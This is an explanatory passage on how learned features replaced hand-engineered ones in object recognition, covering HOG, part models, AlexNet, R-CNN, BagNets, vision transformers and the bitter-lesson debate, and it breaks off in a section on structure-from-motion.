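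Zhu and colleagues did not think HOG was the obstacle, because other models did better with the same features. On faces, rigid templates reached 76% with 900 examples, while a part model reached 91% with fewer than 200, although people had marked the positions of the parts for it. Zhu and colleagues point out that a part model is equivalent to a huge set of rigid templates, about 10²⁰ of them, one for each arrangement of the parts. The templates share the same part filters, so a nose in one training image helps with every arrangement that includes a nose. The model can also score arrangements that never occurred in training.

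To separate these two advantages, they built a version that shared its filters but allowed only the part arrangements found in the training images. It scored 85% on faces. By that measure, sharing filters accounted for nine points of the fifteen-point improvement, and new arrangements for the other six. On buses, where nobody had marked the parts, the improvement was smaller. Rigid templates scored 56%, the part model 63% and the restricted version 64%.

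Part models also levelled off. *Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) reports that their average precision on cars and horses rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images and then stopped rising. A detector that trains a separate classifier for each example kept improving throughout, but its scores stayed below those of the part model.

### People in place of single stages

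In *Finding the Weakest Link in Person Detectors* (2011), Parikh and Zitnick divided a part-based detector into four stages: computing features, finding parts, judging whether the parts are arranged like a person, and removing duplicate boxes. They then had workers on Mechanical Turk do the job of one or more stages.

To find parts, the workers looked at small patches in random order and labelled each as a head, torso, arm, hand, leg, foot, another part of a person, or no person. Ten workers labelled each patch. Workers judging arrangements saw coloured blobs marking where the parts were, without the photograph. Each group got roughly the information the program would have had at that stage.

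The test used 50 fairly easy photographs from the INRIA collection and 100 harder ones from PASCAL. The fully automatic detector had an average precision of 71% on the first set and 46% on the second. On PASCAL, having people find the parts raised average precision by as much as 24 points. Letting people see the whole scene and remove duplicate detections raised it by as much as 15. Having people judge the arrangement of the parts made no consistent difference, so the springs in the part model seem to have handled arrangement well enough already.

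Parikh and Zitnick could not extract the features that human brains use, so they varied the images that the workers saw. The workers did almost as well without colour or at lower resolution. They did significantly worse, especially on PASCAL, when they saw only normalised gradients, which are close to what HOG is computed from. Some useful information was apparently lost before the part filters were applied.

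The study was small, with 271 people in the photographs, and Parikh and Zitnick rescaled every image so that the faces were the same size. They also found that no mixture of human and machine stages did as well as people who did the whole task from the photograph. They suggest that people may not use this pipeline at all. If so, perfecting each stage could still have left a gap between machine and human performance.

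An earlier experiment compared features, algorithms and data more directly. In *Human-Debugging of Machines*, Parikh and Zitnick describe showing people an image's feature numbers as an abstract pattern, so that nobody could recognise the picture, and asking them to learn categories from examples. People did no better than standard learning algorithms, and extra examples hardly helped them. The choice of features affected accuracy more than the algorithm or the amount of data did. But the human scores depended heavily on the display. On one task, people got 34% right when the numbers appeared as bars and 50% when they appeared as a heat map, so a better display might have changed the comparison.

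### Turning HOG back into pictures

*Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2012) begins with a photograph in which a part model confidently detected a car in open water. The mistake makes no sense to a person looking at the photograph. Vondrick and his colleagues wrote a program, known as HOGgles, that turns HOG numbers back into a picture so that people can see the information the detector had.

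Many different photographs produce nearly the same HOG numbers, so no exact reversal exists. HOGgles relies on a dictionary of about 1,000 pairs, which it learns from about a million image patches. Each pair consists of a small piece of image and the matching piece of HOG. In symbols,

x ≈ Uα and y ≈ Vα

where x is the list of pixels, y is the list of HOG numbers, U holds the image pieces and V holds the matching HOG pieces. The list α gives the amount of each piece, and both equations use the same α. Given only y, the program looks for a short recipe that reproduces it from the HOG pieces. If the recipe is 0.7 of piece 12 plus 0.3 of piece 40, the program draws 0.7 of image piece 12 plus 0.3 of image piece 40.

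When Vondrick and colleagues did this with the patch of water, the result looked like a car. They did the same with other high-confidence false detections of people, chairs and cars, and those pictures also looked like the objects the detector had reported. The original photographs included buses that the detector had labelled as chairs and cherries that it had labelled as people.

One of their examples, a photograph of a man standing in a dark room, shows how a sensible design choice can contribute to this. The normalisation that makes HOG insensitive to exposure also amplifies faint edges in the shadows. As a result, the reconstruction shows the structure of the wall and a chair, which a person can't see in the photograph. A detector has to cope with that extra clutter.

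Vondrick and colleagues concluded that for such errors "the features are to blame", and that larger datasets or better learning algorithms probably would not fix them. In a longer version, *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues tested how well people could do with HOG alone. They took around 5,000 windows per class from the part model's most confident detections, of which about a fifth were correct, and showed each window's HOG reconstruction to 25 people.

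People tied with the part model on cars and did slightly better on chairs. Cats seemed to leave the most room for improvement. People did slightly worse than the model on the "person" class, perhaps because humans readily imagine people in vague drawings. When people saw the original photographs of chairs instead of the reconstructions, they were almost perfect, so the photographs contained enough information to identify the chairs, and most of it was missing from the reconstructions.

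Some of that loss may have happened in the reconstruction. In a separate test with 20 classes, people named the object correctly from a HOGgles picture only 38% of the time, compared with 19% for the usual drawing of HOG as short strokes. The windows were also among those the part model scored highest, which would include many of the cases where HOG is especially misleading.

Vondrick was an author of both this work and the study of training data, whose conclusions about HOG conflict less than they seem to. Zhu and colleagues got their large gain from the same features on faces, using parts that people had marked, and the gain on buses was about half as big. A better model could evidently get more out of HOG, at least for some objects. Neither group expected much from giving the existing detectors more data.

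### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that learned its features from the pixels of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs instead of using SIFT and HOG. The network, now called AlexNet, had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, with 650,000 units and 60 million weights. LeNet, the digit reader of the 1990s, had the same basic design but about a thousandth as many weights.

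Training took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, sold mainly for video games. Each card had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so Krizhevsky and colleagues split it between the two. They also changed the older recipe. Each unit outputs max(x, 0), which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, and this made training several times faster. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in two of the fully connected layers at each training step. This prevents units from depending on particular other units and makes the network less likely to memorise its training images. They also trained the network on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs.

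AlexNet could be compared directly with the best hand-engineered method on the 2010 ImageNet test set because the set's labels were public. Classifiers trained on Fisher vectors of SIFT descriptors had a top-5 error of 25.7%, and AlexNet had 17.0%. When only the first guess counted, the errors were 45.7% and 37.5%.

In the 2012 competition, the team's best entry had a top-5 error of 15.3% on 100,000 test images. The runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors of different features, had an error of 26.2%. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the much larger full ImageNet collection. Averaging five networks trained only on the competition's images gave an error of 16.4%, so the extra data explains little of the lead.

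### Would it work for detection?

At the competition's workshop that year, researchers argued about how far the result would carry over to finding objects in PASCAL photographs, which Girshick and colleagues describe as the central issue. There were good reasons for doubt. The 2007 PASCAL training set had only about 13,000 labelled boxes, very few for a network with 60 million weights. Units high up in AlexNet also respond to areas of the image 195 pixels wide, spaced 32 pixels apart, which makes it hard to place a box precisely. An early network trained to predict box positions directly scored 30.5% on VOC 2007, below the 33.7% scored by the best public version of the deformable part model.

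Girshick had helped to develop those part models. The new system, R-CNN (short for "regions with CNN features", where CNN means convolutional neural network), kept much of the old pipeline:

1. Selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. The program stretches or squashes each region to 227×227 pixels, whatever its shape.
3. A version of AlexNet turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
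4. A linear SVM for each class scores those numbers.
5. The program discards any box that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring box of the same class.

The main change was the third step, where learned features replaced HOG or SIFT.

To get around the shortage of boxes, Girshick and colleagues first trained the network to classify ImageNet photographs. They then replaced its last layer, which had 1,000 outputs, with one for PASCAL's 20 classes and background, and continued training on regions from PASCAL photographs, a step called fine-tuning. They started fine-tuning at a tenth of the original learning rate to avoid wiping out what the network had already learned.

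| System | mAP on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| Deformable part model with HOG | 33.7% |
| R-CNN without fine-tuning, best layer | 46.2% |
| R-CNN with fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| With a final adjustment of the boxes | 58.5% |
| With a deeper, 16-layer network | 66.0% |

Fine-tuning added 8.0 points, but R-CNN was already well ahead without it. On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% after adjusting the boxes. An older system that used SIFT, visual words and a spatial pyramid scored 35.1%, and the part model scored 33.4%. The comparison with the SIFT system is the most informative because both systems got their region proposals from the same procedure, so better proposals cannot explain R-CNN's lead over it.

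The gains varied a lot between classes. Average precision on VOC 2010 rose from 27.0% to 69.9% for cats and from 17.8% to 70.0% for dogs, but only from 35.5% to 35.9% for bottles. The large gain for cats fits the HOGgles experiment, which had suggested that cats had the most room for improvement.

Learning the features was not enough alone. Two other groups had already put learned features into part models. One added descriptions of short contours to HOG and gained 2.5 points over its own baseline, and the other replaced HOG with a learned dictionary of small patches and gained 4 points over its own. Both used shallow features, without AlexNet's stack of layers, and R-CNN beat both systems by about 20 points or more.

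R-CNN also improved quickly. The first version by Girshick and colleagues scored 48% on VOC 2007. The score later rose to 66.0%, partly because they downloaded and fine-tuned a 16-layer classification network that researchers at Oxford had built for the 2014 ImageNet competition. This network took about seven times as long to run, but it greatly improved detection.

More training data now also helped. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014) nearly tripled the number of labelled boxes, from about 13,000 to 37,000, and R-CNN's score rose from 54.1% to 59.2%. They also trained the network from random weights, without ImageNet. It scored 40.7% with the smaller set, already more than the part model, and 52.3% with the larger one. The rigid HOG templates had stopped improving after a few hundred examples per class,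 but those tests used different photographs and training methods, so the comparison is only approximate.

### Using the features without retraining them

R-CNN's score without fine-tuning suggested that the features learned from ImageNet could be useful for tasks the network had never trained on. Jeff Donahue and others tested this by running photographs through a trained AlexNet and giving the outputs of one of its layers to a simple classifier. According to Agrawal and colleagues, these features produced the best results then known on several standard classification datasets. The tasks included recognising scenes and distinguishing closely related categories. Ali Sharif Razavian and others soon got similar results on a wider range of problems.

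Agrawal and colleagues ran similar tests. One test was to identify which of PASCAL's 20 kinds of object appear in a VOC 2007 photograph. They trained a classifier on each layer's output, leaving the network unchanged.

| Source of the features | mAP for classification on VOC 2007 |
|---|---|
| First convolutional layer | 24.4% |
| Second | 45.1% |
| Third | 50.5% |
| Fourth | 54.2% |
| Fifth | 65.6% |
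| First fully connected layer | 72.1% |
| Second fully connected layer | 74.3% |

The improved Fisher vectors of 2010 had scored 58.3% on this benchmark, between the scores of the fourth and fifth layers. The first layer mostly detects edges and colours, so it resembles the starting point of SIFT and HOG. Alone, this layer did much worse than a complete hand-engineered pipeline, and the network did better only after several more layers.

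A second test used photographs of 397 kinds of scene. A network trained from random weights on about 54,000 of these photographs was right 35.7% of the time. Using features from the ImageNet network without further adjustment raised accuracy to 48.4%, and fine-tuning raised it to 52.2%. Although ImageNet's labels are for objects, learning to predict them produced better features for recognizing scenes than training on the scene photographs alone.

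Agrawal and colleagues had worried that long training might fit the network too closely to ImageNet and make its features less useful elsewhere. But when they checked the features at intervals during training, performance on PASCAL kept improving, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

### How the remaining stages disappeared

R-CNN used learned features, but it was still a pipeline of separate stages. People had designed the method for proposing regions and the rule for removing duplicates. The network, the SVMs and the box adjustment were each trained separately. It was also slow, because it ran the whole network about 2,000 times for each photograph. Over the next seven years, researchers moved these stages into the network one after another.

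Fast R-CNN (2015) runs the convolutional layers once over the entire photograph. For each proposed region, it takes the matching part of the resulting grid and shrinks it to a fixed size. The network outputs both the class and the corrected box, replacing the SVMs and the separate box adjustment, and one round of training improves both outputs together. According to Kovashka, training time fell from 84 hours to 9.5, and the time to process a photograph fell from 47 seconds to 0.32, not counting the region proposals. Accuracy rose slightly, from 66.0% to 66.9%.

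Selective search was now the slowest part. Faster R-CNN, from the same year, replaced it with a small network that slides over the same grid of features. At each position, this network considers a few boxes of preset sizes and shapes, judges whether each contains an object and adjusts its edges. The proposals then come almost for free, because the features already exist. Kovashka gives these overall figures for VOC 2007:

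| System | mAP | Time per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable part model | 33.7% | 14 seconds |
| R-CNN | 66.0% | 20 seconds |
| Fast R-CNN | 70.0% | 2 seconds |
| Faster R-CNN | 73.2% | 0.14 seconds |

The last two systems trained on extra PASCAL photographs, which explains some of their lead over R-CNN.

People still chose the preset boxes, and a fixed rule still removed duplicates. DETR, which researchers at Facebook published in 2020, got rid of both. It uses a transformer, a kind of network that can draw on every part of the image when it processes any one part. DETR always outputs 100 predictions, each with a box and a label, and the label can be "no object".

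During training, the program pairs each real object with one prediction, choosing the pairs that give the best overall match. If a photograph contains two bicycles, the program pairs each with its own prediction and trains the other 98 predictions to output "no object". A second box on the same bicycle therefore counts as an error, even if it is in the right place. The network learns to avoid duplicates, so nobody has to write a rule for removing them.

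DETR was about as accurate overall as a carefully tuned Faster R-CNN on COCO, a larger detection benchmark. It was better on large objects and worse on small ones, and it took much longer to train. This last step simplified the system but did not clearly make it more accurate. Most of the improvement in accuracy had come years earlier, when learned features replaced HOG and SIFT.

### How quickly everyone switched

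Entrants in the ImageNet competition switched to convolutional networks quickly. Most had done so by 2013, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that almost every team used them in 2014. The winning top-5 error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues say that methods based on Fisher vectors also evolved and performed strongly in every competition from 2010 to 2014, but the networks improved faster.

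Switching to convolutional networks did not guarantee a good result, because using them well took skill that some teams had not yet acquired. In ImageNet's first detection contest, in 2013, most of the leading entries used convolutional networks, but so did the entry that came last. Entries with networks scored between 1.0% and 22.6%. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same test.

Trying a network did become easier, though. Caffe, the software that both Girshick and Agrawal used, was free, and people shared trained networks online. A researcher with a working pipeline could replace SIFT with features from a downloaded network and see within days whether the results improved.

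Researchers knew that switching to learned features meant giving up some understanding. In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues expected learned features to replace SIFT and HOG for a wide variety of problems, while acknowledging that "we understand much less about the nature of the features" inside large networks. They proposed studying the networks more closely but did not suggest waiting for the results before using learned features.

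In 2026, recognition still relies on learned features, and users no longer have to choose from a fixed list of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned pictures. Given only the names of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, it could classify ImageNet photographs about as accurately as a standard 50-layer network trained on ImageNet's labels. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. General-purpose chatbots also answer questions about photographs, so someone who wants to tell bicycles from cars can often ask one.

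## Why did learned features win?

AlexNet differed from the Fisher vector systems it beat in several ways. It computed features from other features through many layers, learned all of these features in a single training procedure, and used far more computation. It also arrived soon after ImageNet made more than a million labelled photographs available, in a field whose public contests rewarded only accuracy. Any of these factors could explain the result, and the explanation matters for constructed AI. If learned features won mainly because labels became plentiful, for example, designed parts might still compete where data is scarce.

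### A limit that more data cannot remove

More labelled data can't be the whole explanation, because the Fisher vector teams in the 2012 ImageNet competition could train on the same photographs and still made more errors than the winning network.

One reason is that a classifier has to give the same answer for any two images whose features are identical. Imagine 100 image windows that all produce the same HOG numbers, of which 80 show cars and 20 show open water. The best a classifier can do is answer "car" every time and be wrong about 20 of them. A million more examples would pin down the 80:20 split more exactly, but the classifier would still be wrong about a fifth of such windows. In general, if φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and y is a possible label,

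lowest possible error = average over x of [1 − max over y of P(y | φ(x))]

A real classifier does worse than this because it learns its weights from a limited number of examples. This extra error, called estimation error, shrinks with more examples, but the minimum set by the features does not, so fixed features limit how accurate the classifier can become.

A network that learns its features can change what it discards, so its minimum can be lower. In exchange, it has many more weights to set, and with few examples it sets them badly. Suppose that training on n labelled examples gives these error rates, in percent:

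hand-engineered features: 20 + 100/√n

learned features: 5 + 400/√n

| Labelled examples | Error with hand-engineered features | Error with learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 45% |
| 400 | 25% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20.1% | 5.4% |

With 100 examples, the hand-engineered features perform better, and anyone who tested both systems would be right to choose them. Above 400 examples, the learned system does better. Going from 10,000 examples to a million reduces the learned system's error by 3.6 points, but the hand-engineered system's error by only 0.9.

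Real curves roughly follow this pattern. Rigid HOG templates levelled off early, while R-CNN kept gaining from extra boxes. But a flat curve doesn't prove that the features are the limit, because the form of the classifier can also limit performance. This is why part models got more out of HOG than rigid templates did.

PASCAL also gives a rough idea of how much training data learned features needed to overtake hand-engineered ones in detection. When Agrawal and colleagues trained R-CNN's network on PASCAL's boxes alone, it beat the part model by seven points, and ImageNet's labels added about 13 more. Better region proposals probably explain little of the seven-point lead, since an older SIFT system with the same kind of proposals beat the part model by less than two points on VOC 2010.

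### Learned features in an old detector

In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) came close to a controlled test of the features. They first showed that a deformable part model is already a convolutional network with a fixed number of layers.

Sliding a root filter or a part filter over a grid of HOG numbers is a convolution. The springs correspond to pooling, the step in which a network summarises neighbouring values. In max pooling, each position takes the highest value within k cells. The part model's version is

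D(p) = max over q of [f(q) − d(p − q)]

where f(q) is the filter's response at position q and d is the deformation cost. If d is zero within k cells and infinite beyond them, this is ordinary max pooling. In the earlier bicycle example, the front wheel's filter had a response of 0.5 at its anchor and 1.5 two cells higher. Max pooling over two cells would return 1.5, while the spring subtracts 0.4 and returns 1.1. Adding up the parts at their anchor positions is another convolution, with a kernel that holds a single 1 for each part and zeros elsewhere. Choosing between a front-view and a side-view model means taking the larger of two outputs.

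Part models and convolutional networks were therefore rather similar, but they differed in how much their designers left to training. For instance, a simple rule placed the anchors in a part model, although Girshick and colleagues point out that the kernel that encodes their positions could also be trained.

They then replaced HOG with the output of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer. They kept the network's weights fixed and trained only the part model, in the usual way.

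| Features | mAP on VOC 2007 without parts | With eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| HOG | 25.2% | 33.7% |
| AlexNet's fifth layer | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Adding parts raised the score by 8.5 points with HOG but only 1.1 with the learned features. The researchers suspected that the fifth layer was already detecting parts, since some of its outputs respond to cat heads, faces or the upper left quarter of a circle. To test this, they dropped the explicit parts and let each output spread to neighbouring cells, so that its exact position mattered less. This simpler model scored highest, at 45.2%.

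The 11.5-point lead over HOG may overstate what the features contributed. The new detector also trained on a different kind of negative example, boxes that only partly cover a real object. Without those, it scored 38.8%, about five points ahead of the HOG detector, which had not used them either. The features probably account for between 5 and 11.5 points, depending on how much the new examples would have helped HOG, and even five points is a substantial gain. But AlexNet had learned its features from ImageNet, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain came from learning the features and how much came from the extra labels.

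### What separate stages cost

Suppose each stage of a four-stage pipeline works correctly 90% of the time. If the failures are independent and no stage can repair an earlier mistake, the whole pipeline works 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 65.6% of the time. Perfecting one stage raises this only to 72.9%. For the pipeline to reach 90%, every stage would have to reach 97.4%.

Tuning the stages separately can make the whole system worse, because a stage's own score may be a poor measure of how useful its output is to later stages. For example, suppose the first stage proposes regions and the second rejects those without a bicycle. On a test with 100 bicycles and 100 patches of background, the second stage keeps every bicycle it receives and rejects 90% of the background.

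| First-stage setting | Bicycles missed | Background passed on | First-stage errors | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| Lenient | 2 | 30 | 32 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

An engineer who tunes the first stage alone will choose the strict setting. End-to-end training tunes the first stage to reduce the final error. It favours the lenient setting because the second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover a missed bicycle. Good engineers make this trade-off by hand. Selective search, for instance, proposes far more regions than a photograph has objects. But a pipeline has many settings, and changing one stage can change the best choice for all the others.

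Joint training produced uneven gains in detection. It added less than a point to Fast R-CNN's score, whereas fine-tuning had added eight points to R-CNN's. According to Girshick and colleagues, most of R-CNN's gain came through its final fully connected layers. With only the convolutional layers, fine-tuning raised the score from 44.2% to 47.3%.

Joint training had a bigger role inside the network, where it produced the features. Nobody can measure that contribution by removing only joint training, because AlexNet's features would not exist without it.

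### How much depth, and for what

Shallow learned features had improved part models only slightly. In the comparison by Girshick and colleagues, the part model that used a learned dictionary of small patches scored about ten points lower than the part models that used deep features. R-CNN's later switch to a 16-layer network also suggests that depth helped, though the deeper network needed much more computation.

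In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) found that a network can classify images fairly well using local features, without assembling them into whole objects. This challenges a common explanation of why depth helps, which is that later layers assemble edges into wheels and wheels into bicycles.

Brendel and Bethge's BagNets are versions of a standard 50-layer network that process only a small patch at a time. They replaced many of the network's 3×3 kernels with 1×1 kernels, which don't combine neighbouring positions, so that each output depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. The network turns every patch into 2,048 numbers, and a linear classifier turns those into a score for each ImageNet category. The model then averages the scores over the picture. Like a bag of visual words, it ignores where the patches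 are, so a picture of five loose wheels would score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

| System | Top-5 error on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Best older bag-of-features systems | About 25% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 19.5% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 12.4% |
| VGG-16, the 16-layer network, on whole images | 9.9% |

Brendel and Bethge describe 19.5% as AlexNet's level. AlexNet's competition entries did better, partly by averaging several networks. A 17-pixel patch is about as wide as the 16×16 grid of samples that SIFT summarises in 128 numbers. So a large part of the improvement could be gained by describing small patches better, without any information about how they fit together.

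Some ordinary networks seem to work in a similar way. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs into textures that kept local detail but lost the overall shapes. People find many of these images very hard to recognise, but VGG-16's error rose only from 9.9% to 20.6%. Deeper, more accurate networks relied more on combinations of distant parts. Brendel and Bethge concluded that most of the progress since the older systems came from better tuning rather than a different strategy.

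The BagNet result casts doubt on the idea that designed systems lost because they could not represent whole objects. Depth could still explain why learned features won, because a BagNet has many layers, trained together on ImageNet's labels, and uses all of them to describe a patch.

BagNets also recover some of the readability lost with learned features. Because the network adds up the scores of individual patches, anyone can see which patches led to a decision. It recognises tench, a large fish, partly by fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. It is still unclear how the network scores each patch. A BagNet processes about 155 images per second, compared with 570 for the ordinary 50-layer network.

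### The bitter lesson and its critics

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers a more general explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective", mainly because the cost of computing keeps falling. In his account, building their own knowledge into a system satisfies researchers and helps at first, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who instead scaled up search or learning. Researchers could in principle do both, but Sutton says that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and that built-in knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

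Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He writes that early vision researchers looked for edges, simple solid shapes called generalised cylinders, or SIFT features, and that "today all this is discarded". Modern networks, he says, keep only convolution and certain kinds of invariance.

"Discarded" is too strong, because AlexNet's first layer learned to detect edges and the part model's springs are a form of pooling. The rest of the pattern fits PASCAL well, where results improved rapidly at first, plateaued, and then jumped with learned features. Sutton also thinks researchers become psychologically committed to an approach. The vision case is weaker evidence for this, since Girshick, for one, moved from part models to R-CNN.

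The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. People design the architecture of a network, and convolution builds in their knowledge that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks expected that making a network learn this would increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also put knowledge into the training photographs and their labels. Networks still lacked some knowledge that would have helped them. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks wanted any comparison to count everything a solution requires, including human work and energy.

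People supplied all of ImageNet's labels, down to the breeds of dog, which supports the point about labels. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* makes the same argument about language models. It says Sutton's essay is about knowledge that researchers build into a system, which leaves a "giant loophole" for knowledge that enters through the training data. Sutton has since accepted part of this. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described language models as a way of using massive computation but also of "putting in lots of human knowledge". AlexNet also combined computation with human knowledge, which it got from the labels. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models, which would be another instance of the bitter lesson.

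Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought the argument depended on data. His reply, quoted by Clark (2019) in *Import AI 143*, starts from the trade-off shown in the two learning curves above: a model needs little human-designed structure when it has enough data, and human knowledge has to fill the gaps when it doesn't. His example was self-driving cars, where computation can't solve most of the problems and a model needs some built-in understanding of, say, physics. Welling's version is more useful than Sutton's for predicting a particular contest, because it gives a condition under which the designed system should win.

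Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, objects to Sutton's use of the word "ultimately", which could mean five years or a hundred. Deep Blue, the chess computer in Sutton's first example, examined about 200 million positions a second, but it evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many of them based on expert knowledge. Nielsen guesses that a purely self-taught program would have lost to it in 1997. SIFT was similarly successful from 1999 until 2012. Nielsen also notes that Sutton's examples leave out problems that people solve well by hand, such as writing an operating system. Since the examples include only contests that learning won, they can't show how often it wins.

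The first reader to comment on Brooks's post thought both sides were right. Learning large sets of filters worked better than designing SIFT and HOG by hand, but networks still need built-in knowledge. The built-in constraints should rule out wrong solutions and leave the right ones available. HOG fails to do this when it gives a car and a patch of water the same description. Convolution does much better, since it makes the network treat all positions alike without discarding what is at each one.

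### Giving up convolution

A year and a half after Brooks's reply, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), by Dosovitskiy and others, introduced the vision transformer to test whether a network needs convolution at all. The transformer cuts a photograph of 224×224 pixels into 196 square patches, each 16 pixels wide, and turns every patch into a list of numbers. From the first layer on, it can relate any patch to any other. A convolutional network starts with neighbouring pixels and applies the same kernel everywhere, whereas a transformer has to learn from examples which patches are neighbours and how to recognise a wheel wherever it appears. Some structure is still built in, since people chose the patches and the network converts them all with the same weights.

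Vision transformers trained on the ImageNet competition's 1.3 million photographs did a few percentage points worse than convolutional networks of the same size, according to *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023). When they trained first on the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million photographs, or on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of roughly 300 million, they overtook the convolutional networks and matched or beat the best results on several benchmarks. The two curves cross again here, but this time convolution was the structure with the early advantage. Brooks had expected that learning this structure would take many orders of magnitude more computation. The full ImageNet collection is about eleven times as large as the competition's subset, though the number of photographs is only a rough guide to the computation needed for training.

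Transformers had an advantage in computation as well as data. Zhang and colleagues report that convolutional networks can match much of the transformers' progress but need more computation to do it, and that Nvidia's recent chips have widened this gap. So convolution became a relatively inefficient way to get the same result, but it apparently did not impose the kind of hard limit on accuracy that HOG did.

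OpenAI's image-GPT went further. It reduced each pixel to one of 512 colours, used operations that ignore position, and relied on its enormous size to learn the rest. *On the Bias Against Inductive Biases* (2021) objects that few researchers have the resources for this approach, and explores which kinds of built-in structure help smaller networks.

Vision researchers still disagree about what counts as built-in knowledge. In early 2026 Vincent Sitzmann argued that three-dimensional models of a scene are a hand-crafted representation, the kind Sutton warned about. Brown IVL, a research lab at Brown University, replied in *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026) that depth and shape are physical quantities that instruments such as CT scanners can measure. The lab added that some 3D object generators learned from fewer than a million examples, while image generators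 need billions of pictures. The tasks are different, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits Welling's view that the right structure can substitute for data.

### Twenty years of abstracts

In *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, Yousefi and Collins (2024) tried to measure how far the field had moved toward Sutton's view. They sampled 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) scored each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 10 on five questions, including whether the work relied more on learning than on human engineering and whether it would keep improving with more computation. Average scores on both of these questions rose over the period, most sharply between 2015 and 2020.

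Yousefi and Collins also compared papers' total scores with their citation counts. Up to 2014, a paper's score explained at most 5% of the variation in citations (on a logarithmic scale) among papers from the same year. That share rose to 17% in 2015 and was about 13% in the next two years, but it was close to zero by 2021.

The weakness is in the grading, which Yousefi and Collins did not check against human ratings. The models agreed fairly well on four of the five questions, but they all used the same instructions, which listed "deep learning" as an example of learning and "hand-crafted features" as an example of engineering. A model could produce the rising trend just by matching the vocabulary of deep learning. The search scores give some reason to suspect this. They did not show a similar rise, even though the instructions counted gradient descent as a kind of search and neural networks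 generally train by gradient descent. The study confirms that vision researchers changed their methods, but it doesn't show whether they did so for Sutton's reasons.

### Which explanations hold up

The strongest evidence is against fixed features, because learned features still won when researchers kept most of the old detector. Labelled data made the lead much larger, but it doesn't explain the timing very well, since PASCAL already had enough labelled boxes in 2007 for a network to beat the part model. Researchers then may have lacked fast enough graphics cards, the training improvements that Krizhevsky and colleagues introduced, or both.

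Depth, joint training and computation are much harder to separate. Deeper networks usually need more computation, and the successful ones learned their features with all the layers trained together. A proper test would train both shallow and deep networks in each of two ways, jointly and layer by layer, with the same labels and the same amount of computation.

Benchmarks can't explain why hand-engineered systems began to lose, because those systems had been winning under the same kind of scoring for years. But scoring only accuracy did affect what could replace them. A BagNet scores 2.5 points below VGG-16 on ImageNet, and that score doesn't reflect how easily people can trace its decisions.

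If the designed parts of a constructed AI system discard information the task needs, as HOG does, they will limit the whole system however much data and computation it has. Parts that only guide the learning, as convolution does, can become a disadvantage as data grows, but a system built from them can still perform close to the best.

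## Where did engineered components last, and for how long?

Object recognition switched to learned features within about three years, but engineered parts lasted longer in some other fields, and a few are still in use in 2026. Three cases are unusually well documented: reconstructing scenes in 3D from photographs, training image classifiers under a privacy guarantee, and chess.

### Reconstructing a scene from photographs

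Suppose someone walks around a parked bicycle and takes fifty photographs. Structure-from-motion is the task of working out, from the photographs alone, where the camera was each time and where points on the bicycle are in space. A classical program finds SIFT keypoints, matches them between photographs and estimates rough camera positions from the matches. It then triangulates each point, which means finding where the lines of sight from several cameras cross. Finally, a step called bundle adjustment shifts all the cameras and points together to minimise

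Σ ‖xᵢₖ − π(Pᵢ, Xₖ)‖²

Here xᵢₖ is the pixel where point k appears in photograph i, Pᵢ holds the camera's position, direction and lens settings, Xₖ is the point's position in space, and π is the formula for projecting a point onto a photograph. Real programs also limit the influence of bad matches.

The projection formula is standard geometry. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels, a point 2 metres to the right and 10 metres ahead appears 1,000 × 2/10 = 200 pixels right of centre. At that distance, one pixel corresponds to one centimetre, so if the program has placed the camera 5 centimetres too far left, it predicts 205 pixels, and the 5-pixel discrepancy reveals the mistake.

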